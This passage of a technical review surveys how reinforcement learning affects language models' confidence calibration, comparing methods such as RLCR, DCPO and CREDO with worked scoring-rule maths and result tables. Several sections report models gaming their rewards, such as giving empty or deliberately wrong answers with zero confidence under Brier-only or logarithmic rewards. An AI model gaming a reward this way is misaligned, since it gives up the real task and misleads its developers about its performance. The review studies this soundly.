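After training on HotpotQA, the model got 37% of the questions wrong and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37. On out-of-domain questions, it got 46% wrong and had an ECE of 0.46. When a model's stated confidence is always 100%, its ECE equals its error rate, so this model's stated confidence was evidently very close to 100% throughout.

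A model can therefore become more accurate and get a lower ECE even though its confidence doesn't help users distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On HotpotQA, ECE fell because fewer answers were wrong. On the other tests, accuracy hardly changed, so the extra confidence raised ECE. PCE would not have revealed the problem, because it also equals the error rate when a model is always certain. An AUROC of 0.50 does reveal it, as would counting how often the model states each level of confidence. A developer who withheld every answer with a confidence below 90% would have withheld almost none.

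However, the base model's confidence was already a poor guide to whether its answers were correct. Its stated confidence averaged about 93%, and its AUROC of 0.54 was barely better than chance. Newer models also start out with high confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any further training, and each model gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses. Most of their wrong answers also came with high confidence.

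### Why a binary reward favors certainty

Suppose a model has to say whether a proposed answer is right, and answers of this kind are right 70% of the time. If it says "yes" with probability s, its expected binary reward is:

0.7 × s + 0.3 × (1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s

This is highest when s = 1, so reinforcement learning pushes the model to say "yes" every time. Supervised finetuning minimizes a different quantity:

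−0.7 × ln s − 0.3 × ln(1 − s)

This is lowest when s = 0.7, which is the calibrated probability. Xie and colleagues made this argument in general terms and tested it by training Qwen3-4B with supervised finetuning and with GRPO on the same data, which included yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers. Supervised finetuning cut ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88, while GRPO brought no such improvement.

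Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with its thinking mode off, and tested it on the 2024 AIME. During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and PCE rose from 0.312 to 0.362. If the model was overconfident in nearly every group, its accuracy must have risen by about 5 percentage points while its confidence rose by 10. Better accuracy normally lowers PCE, so this increase is stronger evidence of growing overconfidence than the HotpotQA results.

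It is less clear which kind of confidence rose. Ma and colleagues define token-based confidence as the probability of the whole response, but a 500-token response has a probability of only 0.7% even if each token has a probability of 99%. An average of 0.88 is more plausible as the probability of the answer alone, or as a stated confidence.

Their explanation starts from entropy collapse, the narrowing of responses that RLVR tends to cause. A model that has learned to give one answer with near certainty will usually be just as certain on a slightly different question, because its probabilities change smoothly with the input, but the right answer can change abruptly. For example, the primes below 20 sum to 77, and the primes below 24 sum to 100. A model that still answers 77 to the second question may do so with the same confidence.

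### A distortion from GRPO's formula

GRPO can distort confidence even when the reward scores a predicted probability directly. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes and traced their overconfidence to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Without that division, the predictions were well calibrated.

For example, suppose an event occurs 80% of the time, the rollouts predict probabilities close to 80%, and the reward is minus the squared error. Raising the prediction slightly improves the reward at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 when the event occurs and worsens it at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 when it doesn't. Weighted by how often each happens, the two effects cancel (0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6), so the prediction would stay at 80%. But the rewards in a group are about four times as spread out when the event doesn't occur. Dividing by their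 standard deviation makes the two effects equally strong, and since the event occurs more often than not, the prediction rises above 80%.

*AlphaBet* (2026), which trained agents to forecast events, also drops the division. It adds that with several possible outcomes, the distortion can take forms other than overconfidence, such as flattening the predicted probabilities or shifting them from one outcome to another.

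### Why the final answer looks certain

A model writes its answer after its reasoning has reached a conclusion, so the answer's probability can be high even when the answer is wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The models had to reason and then choose an option, in a commonsense quiz or when judging whether a prompt was safe. The paper sampled 64 responses per question before any further training. In 95% to nearly 100% of responses, depending on the model and task, the chosen option had a probability above 99%, whether it was right or wrong.

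Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced each chain of thought with one from another question that supported a different option. The model switched to that option in 92–100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. They conclude that the last step only extracts the conclusion of the reasoning. Its probability measures how clearly the text points to an option, so it is weak evidence that the option is right.

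This also limits what reinforcement learning can do, because it strengthens some of the responses that a model already produces, and almost none of these gave the answer a moderate probability. After GRPO, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the quiz rose from 67% to 74% and its ECE fell from 0.30 to 0.24, which again implies that average confidence hardly changed, from 97% to 98%. The overconfidence was therefore present before this training, but its origin is unclear because Qwen's developers had already trained these models to reason.

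With supervised finetuning, the same model's ECE fell to 0.07. The paper presents this as a contrast between imitation and reinforcement, but the supervised models also answered without a chain of thought, which could account for some or all of the difference.

### Agreement among samples

Results from a third measure make that more plausible. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses per question and grouped those with the same meaning. They took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

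Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the models' original training on text. If a model gives an answer 70% of the time but is right only 60% of the time, it could predict text better by making that answer less likely, and training should produce such an easy improvement. This explanation requires that the model can predict in advance how often it will give each answer, which it can't do on a hard mathematics problem until it has done the reasoning.

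As this predicts, base models became poorly calibrated on mathematics when they wrote a chain of thought. Surprisingly, they were underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but a much smaller share of their responses gave that answer. Models with further training were often overconfident, but when they wrote a chain of thought, they were also underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident only on harder problems.

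RLVR makes responses more alike, so it should raise agreement among them. This would correct the underconfidence where the most common answer is right and worsen calibration where it is wrong. However, the evidence is indirect. The closest comparison in the study used versions of Mistral-7B, and the badly calibrated version had learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, not from a verifier.

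### Signs of doubt earlier in the chain

A model may be less confident in the tokens before its final answer, even if the answer itself always has a probability near 1. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems, one with GRPO and a binary reward and another by imitating a stronger model's correct solutions. They measured confidence by how concentrated the next-token probabilities were at each point.

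Reinforcement learning made the model's confidence before it began to write a misleading predictor of which problems it would solve. The predictor's average AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.32, so the model tended to be more confident on problems it went on to fail. Right and wrong solutions looked almost the same at the start of the chain and became distinguishable once the model had committed to an approach.

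In finished solutions, average confidence was informative enough to improve a vote among many samples:

| Model | Accuracy, vote among all samples | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised finetuning | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.4% | 62.8% |

Over four-fifths of the gain in the last row came from two AIME sets of 30 questions each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The result is still hard to reconcile with a general claim that RLVR destroys information about confidence. In this model, the information was missing before the reasoning began and available once the reasoning was complete. A vote needs only a good ranking, so the result doesn't show that the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

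### Evidence that reasoning models do better

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared the stated confidence of six reasoning models (about 32 billion parameters each) to that of their non-reasoning counterparts. The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy cannot explain all of this advantage. On one set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than its counterpart, GLM-4, but had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

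To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues edited the chains of thought of a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Removing the backtracking and the alternatives it had explored raised ECE on trivia questions from 0.04 to 0.16, about the same as with no reasoning. Removing the part where it discussed its own confidence raised ECE only to 0.06. They also put three examples of exploratory reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, which cut its ECE from 0.15 to 0.03 without training. These results are good evidence that the way a model reasons affects the confidence it states, but weak evidence about the effect of the reward, because some of the reasoning models had learned only by imitation.

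Zeng and colleagues provide more direct evidence on reinforcement learning. They compared two reinforcement-trained models with the supervised models they started from. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, stated confidence changed as follows:

| Model size | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 47% → 58% | 0.34 → 0.22 | 0.85 → 0.87 |
| 32B | 66% → 51% | 0.24 → 0.18 | 0.81 → 0.93 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the more informative case because it became less accurate but better calibrated, which implies that its average confidence fell from about 90% to 70%. Across six tests and both sizes, ECE fell in all 12 comparisons and AUROC rose in nine. DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 on every test, although those two models are less closely matched.

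On factual questions, reinforcement learning also lowered ECE but left the model extremely overconfident. On SimpleQA, the 32-billion-parameter family's ECE was 0.62 after instruction tuning, rose to 0.70 after supervised training on reasoning and returned to 0.62 after reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models can be better calibrated than other models and still be overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all from late 2024 or early 2025. These models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and more reasoning effort made them more confident when they were wrong. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as a model's normal reasoning went on, but that forcing it to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably help. Longer reasoning may therefore help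 only when the model uses it to consider real alternatives. When Mei and colleagues asked models to look for flaws in their reasoning in a second pass, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What could reconcile the results

Differences in the length and style of reasoning could explain much of the conflict. After ordinary RLVR, Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA model averaged only 92 tokens per response, which leaves little room to try an alternative. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested had learned long, exploratory reasoning by imitation before reinforcement training, and could write up to 32,000 tokens. A binary reward doesn't teach either kind of model to report its confidence. But if the reward strengthens checking and backtracking, the chain of thought contains more evidence for the model to use when asked how sure it is.

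A direct test would train two copies of one model with the same binary reward, one using short reasoning chains and the other long, exploratory ones, and compare their stated confidence on questions where both are equally accurate. If long, exploratory chains explain why released reasoning models are better calibrated, AUROC should stay near 0.5 for the short-chain copy and rise for the long-chain copy. If both end up near 0.5, the released models' better calibration probably comes from some other part of their training.

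## Rewards that pay for accurate confidence

A three-way reward can teach a model when to abstain, but it doesn't teach the model to distinguish an answer with a 60% chance of being right from one with a 95% chance. For that, the model has to state a confidence with each answer, and the reward has to depend on that confidence in a way that makes honest reporting the best strategy.

### Proper scoring rules

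A scoring rule gives a penalty that depends on the stated confidence and on whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if stating the true chance of being right gives the lowest expected penalty. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If q is the stated confidence and a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is (q − a)². For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected penalty is:

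p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model's confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when q = p.

Similar formulas can reward overconfidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between q and a, and an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The average penalty is 0.48 for stating 60% confidence and 0.40 for stating 100%.

A proper scoring rule alone is not enough, because a model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on only the Brier score, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

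### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Their main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier penalty from the ordinary binary reward:

reward = a − (q − a)²

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this gives:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
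| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Under RLCR, an answer given with certainty earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. An answer given with zero confidence earns 0, the same as an abstention under the three-way reward. RLCR also scores answers given with confidence between these extremes.

In general, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the true chance that the answer is right. Honest confidence therefore gives p², which is 0.36 here, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Because p² increases with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both results.

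### Why the logarithmic score fails

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Combined with the binary reward, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns on average:

0.6 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07

An answer that is sure to be wrong, stated with zero confidence, earns a reward of 0. The model therefore earns more on average by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

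Giving more weight to correctness lowers that cut-off but never removes it. If a right answer earns λ and S(q, a) is the penalty, the combined reward favors accuracy only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p

For the Brier score, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, the left side is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero.

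Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. Qwen2.5-7B saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. When rewarded with the logarithmic score, it gave such answers almost every time, so its ECE was 0.00 and its accuracy was 0%. With the Brier score, its accuracy was 34.4% and its ECE was 0.02.

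The collapse did not happen on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, so training does not always reach a reward's bad optimum.

### What RLCR achieved

In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to reason, answer, analyze its own uncertainty and then state a confidence. The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR, and with ordinary RLVR plus a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict which answers were right:

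| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Out-of-domain accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR and second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The 0.9-point loss of accuracy on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance, since the test had at most 1,000 questions. AUROC also rose, so the low ECE did not come from giving every answer a confidence of about 62%. Outside the training domain, the RLCR model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

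The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis of uncertainty did. Asking the ordinary RLVR model to analyze its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model without that analysis had an ECE of 0.09.

RLCR's results were less impressive elsewhere. On mathematics, it had the same ECE as the second model (0.10) but was worse at ranking answers, with an AUROC of 0.67 against 0.78. On HotpotQA, it lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE only from 0.36 to 0.23.

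### The objection from gradients

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward harms accuracy. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, RLCR and their own method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). These are averages over five mathematics tests:

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO | Stated | 57.4% | 0.372 |
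| RLCR | Stated | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated | 60.8% | 0.128 |

RLCR scored 3.9 points below ordinary GRPO, but the GRPO model's own score fell 3 points when it had to state its confidence. RLCR also scored 4.3 points below DCPO, which is better evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy, because both models were trained to state their confidence. However, about three-fifths of that gap comes from the two small AIME sets, and the two methods tied at 90.2% on MATH-500.

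Ma and colleagues' explanation uses the gradient of a quantity, which is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises that quantity fastest. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions if the model is overconfident on the question and its right responses tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, with 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 91%, which is too high for 60% accuracy. Training can lower that average by making the most confident responses rarer, but those responses are more often correct, so accuracy falls too.

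However, the proof is incomplete because it treats accuracy as a fixed target for confidence. An overconfident model can also become better calibrated by becoming more accurate. If the penalty is the squared difference between average confidence and accuracy, and accuracy can change, the two gradients conflict only when the covariance between correctness and confidence exceeds the variance of correctness. In the example, the covariance is 0.024 and the variance is 0.24, so the gradients do not conflict.

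RLCR's own penalty also favors accuracy in this example. It compares each response's confidence with that response's outcome, so a correct response given with 95% confidence loses 0.0025 and a wrong one given with 85% confidence loses 0.72. The proposition therefore doesn't show that RLCR's reward has this conflict.

A more likely cause is that RLCR gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts answer wrongly with 95% confidence, and the eighth answers wrongly with 10% confidence. The eighth gets a reward of −0.01 and the others get −0.90, so its advantage is about +0.78 without dividing by the standard deviation. Training then reinforces its faulty reasoning along with its appropriately low confidence. A right answer given with too little confidence can also get a negative advantage if the other rollouts are right and confident. These effects may partly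 cancel out over many groups, but they add noise to what the model learns about solving problems.

### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

DCPO avoids this by splitting each response into two parts. The reasoning and answer tokens get an advantage based only on correctness, and the confidence tokens get one based only on how close the stated confidence is to a target. The target is the average of the response's own outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not) and the fraction of correct responses in its group. If six of eight responses are correct, the target is 0.875 for a correct response and 0.375 for an incorrect one. Including the group's fraction makes the target less noisy, since a single outcome is weak evidence of a question's difficulty.

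Ma and colleagues tested the separation by combining the rewards and keeping the rest of the method the same. Accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3%, and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. This is their best evidence that separate rewards help, although it doesn't show that conflicting gradients are the reason.

DCPO's confidence reward can favor overconfidence. The theorem that justifies it assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, but the reward uses the absolute distance between the stated confidence and its target. In a large group of attempts that is 60% right, the targets are about 0.8 for right attempts and 0.3 for wrong ones. A model that can't tell them apart loses 0.20 on average by stating 80% confidence, and 0.24 by stating its actual accuracy of 60%.

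Later comparisons support the claim about accuracy more than the claim about calibration. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* retrained Qwen3-8B on mathematics three times with each method. Average accuracy was 70.6% for GRPO, 68.2% for RLCR and 72.2% for DCPO, but RLCR had a lower ECE than DCPO (0.16 against 0.22). *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also found that RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics, by 0.6 to 7.4 points across three models. RLCR therefore appears to reduce accuracy, though the size of the reduction varies a lot.

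### An optimum and the path to it

RLCR's theorem is compatible with these losses because it describes the best possible outcome of training and doesn't guarantee that a limited number of noisy updates will reach it. The theorem assumes that a model can pair any answer with any confidence and can match its confidence to the true chance of being right. The gradient result describes one small step from a model that is still overconfident, so it doesn't apply at the optimum, where the model is no longer overconfident.

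The starting model can also make the optimum hard to reach. Wang and colleagues point out that a model learns only from the confidence values it samples, and that most models start out stating only a few high values. Suppose the right value is 60%, but a model states 95% in 99% of its responses and 60% in the other 1%. The push toward 60% is the probability of stating 60% multiplied by the advantage of doing so, or about 0.0012. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

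When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model shifted its confidence among a few common values without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. This may also explain why Qwen3-8B improved so little in the HotpotQA experiment.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised finetuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses per question and replace each stated confidence with a target halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own outcome. They then balance the examples so that the model trains on the whole range of confidence values. The model learns confidence from all the responses but imitates the reasoning only from correct ones. Across 16 tests, CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy stayed similar.

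### Reading confidence without sampling it

A model doesn't have to write its confidence as a number. In September 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* introduced CREDO, which reads confidence from the probabilities of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low:

confidence = P(high) ÷ (P(high) + P(low))

If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1, confidence is 75%. Software calculates this directly, so it can be any value between 0 and 1 and involves no random draw. When a model writes its confidence as a number instead, any variation in that number adds error. A model that should state 60%, but states 50% half the time and 70% the other half, has an expected squared error 0.01 higher than if it always stated 60%.

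The readout also makes training more direct, because the algorithm can calculate exactly how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. With a written number, it gets only the score of the sampled value. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues more generally that reinforcement learning is the right tool when only the result of the chosen action is visible, but that when the correct label is available, training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. Once a verifier has checked an answer, that label is available for confidence, so CREDO uses reinforcement learning for the text and ordinary regression for the confidence.

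It keeps DCPO's mixed target but uses squared error, which avoids the flaw in the plain distance. Mixing still pulls confidence toward the question's average. For example, with groups of eight, if an attempt has a 90% chance of being right on a question the model solves 60% of the time, the readout that minimizes the expected squared error is about 77%.

CREDO also uses the readout to improve accuracy, by giving more weight to rollouts whose outcome differs most from the model's confidence. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on mathematics in one training run per method:

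| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 71.7% | 0.174 | 0.820 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.167 | 0.837 |
| DCPO | 71.5% | 0.222 | 0.846 |
| GRPO and separate predictor | 70.2% | 0.106 | 0.902 |
| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 |

The separate predictor is a small component trained to predict whether each answer is right, and it does not affect the reasoning reward. Its calibration was close to CREDO's, so most of the calibration improvement on these tests did not require rewarding the reasoning model for its confidence. The gap was larger on programming, where CREDO had an ECE of 0.05 and the predictor had 0.13. Much of CREDO's accuracy gain came from the extra weighting, since accuracy fell to 72.1% without it.

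When each model answered only the half of the mathematics questions on which it was most confident, CREDO got 98.6% right, DCPO 95.8% and RLCR 95.2%. CREDO also offered 372 possible confidence thresholds, compared with 22 for DCPO and 15 for RLCR. However, a readout requires access to token probabilities, whereas a written number is visible in the model's text.

Yaldiz and colleagues also adjust probabilities directly, by changing the probability of the chosen option in multiple-choice decisions. Their method lowered ECE by up to 9 points, while accuracy stayed about the same as with ordinary RLVR.

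### Confidence in the reasoning

A month after CREDO, Lee and Lee proposed RL-ARC, in which a model writes one number for its confidence in its answer and another for its confidence in its reasoning. The reward is RLCR's minus a further penalty. This penalty grows with the squared difference between the two numbers when the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

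They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on mathematics and on six sets of other questions:

| | Mathematics accuracy | ECE | Out-of-domain accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 56.9% | 0.40 | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 54.8% | 0.22 | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| RL-ARC | 56.5% | 0.18 | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |

RL-ARC recovered most of the accuracy that RLCR lost. Its out-of-domain ECE was also lower, but its AUROC was the same, so its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On Qwen3-8B, though, out-of-domain AUROC rose from 0.66 to 0.69.

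The formula may explain why ECE can improve without better ranking. The extra penalty makes the reward improper, because a model can reduce the penalty by understating its confidence. If both parts of the penalty have a weight of 1, the expected reward for an answer with a 60% chance of being right is highest when the model states about 48% confidence. With weights of 0.1, the best value is about 59%. Models are usually overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so lowering their confidence overall reduces ECE. In line with this, the penalty on wrong answers accounted for the whole improvement in out-of-domain ECE. Using only the penalty on right answers left ECE at 0.21.

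### What a model learns about its own errors

A lower calibration error doesn't show what a model's confidence depends on. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied this by training ten open models, including versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The models answered without a chain of thought, so accuracy depended mostly on what they already knew or could calculate immediately. The test questions came from categories left out of training.

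Training greatly improved the predictions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). Afterwards, a readout of their internal activity had a correlation of 0.73. Some of the difference may come from using a readout instead of stated confidence.

Yax and colleagues then compared accuracy with consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option. If a model gives one wrong option a probability of 97% and the other three 1% each, its accuracy on that question is 1%, but its consistency is 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. A confidence score based on consistency would be high even though the model almost always gets the question wrong.

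Which of the two the trained confidence followed depended on how close the test was to the training data. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test | With accuracy | With consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, related categories | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, different topics | 0.81 | 0.94 |

On the medical questions, the model was confident when it consistently chose the same option, which was justified when that option was correct, but on many questions it was wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its real accuracy was lower on many questions. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern on medical and general academic questions. Confidence began to follow consistency early in training and accuracy only later, and this later improvement was mostly limited to questions similar to the training data.

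These models learned by regression and did not reason before answering, so the result applies most directly to readouts. A model trained with RLCR might detect a consistent error while analyzing its answer, but this experiment did not test that. If it doesn't, sampling more answers won't help, because the model will repeat the mistake. Developers who need to catch such errors in medicine, for example, would probably have to train the model's confidence on questions with checked answers from closely related topics.
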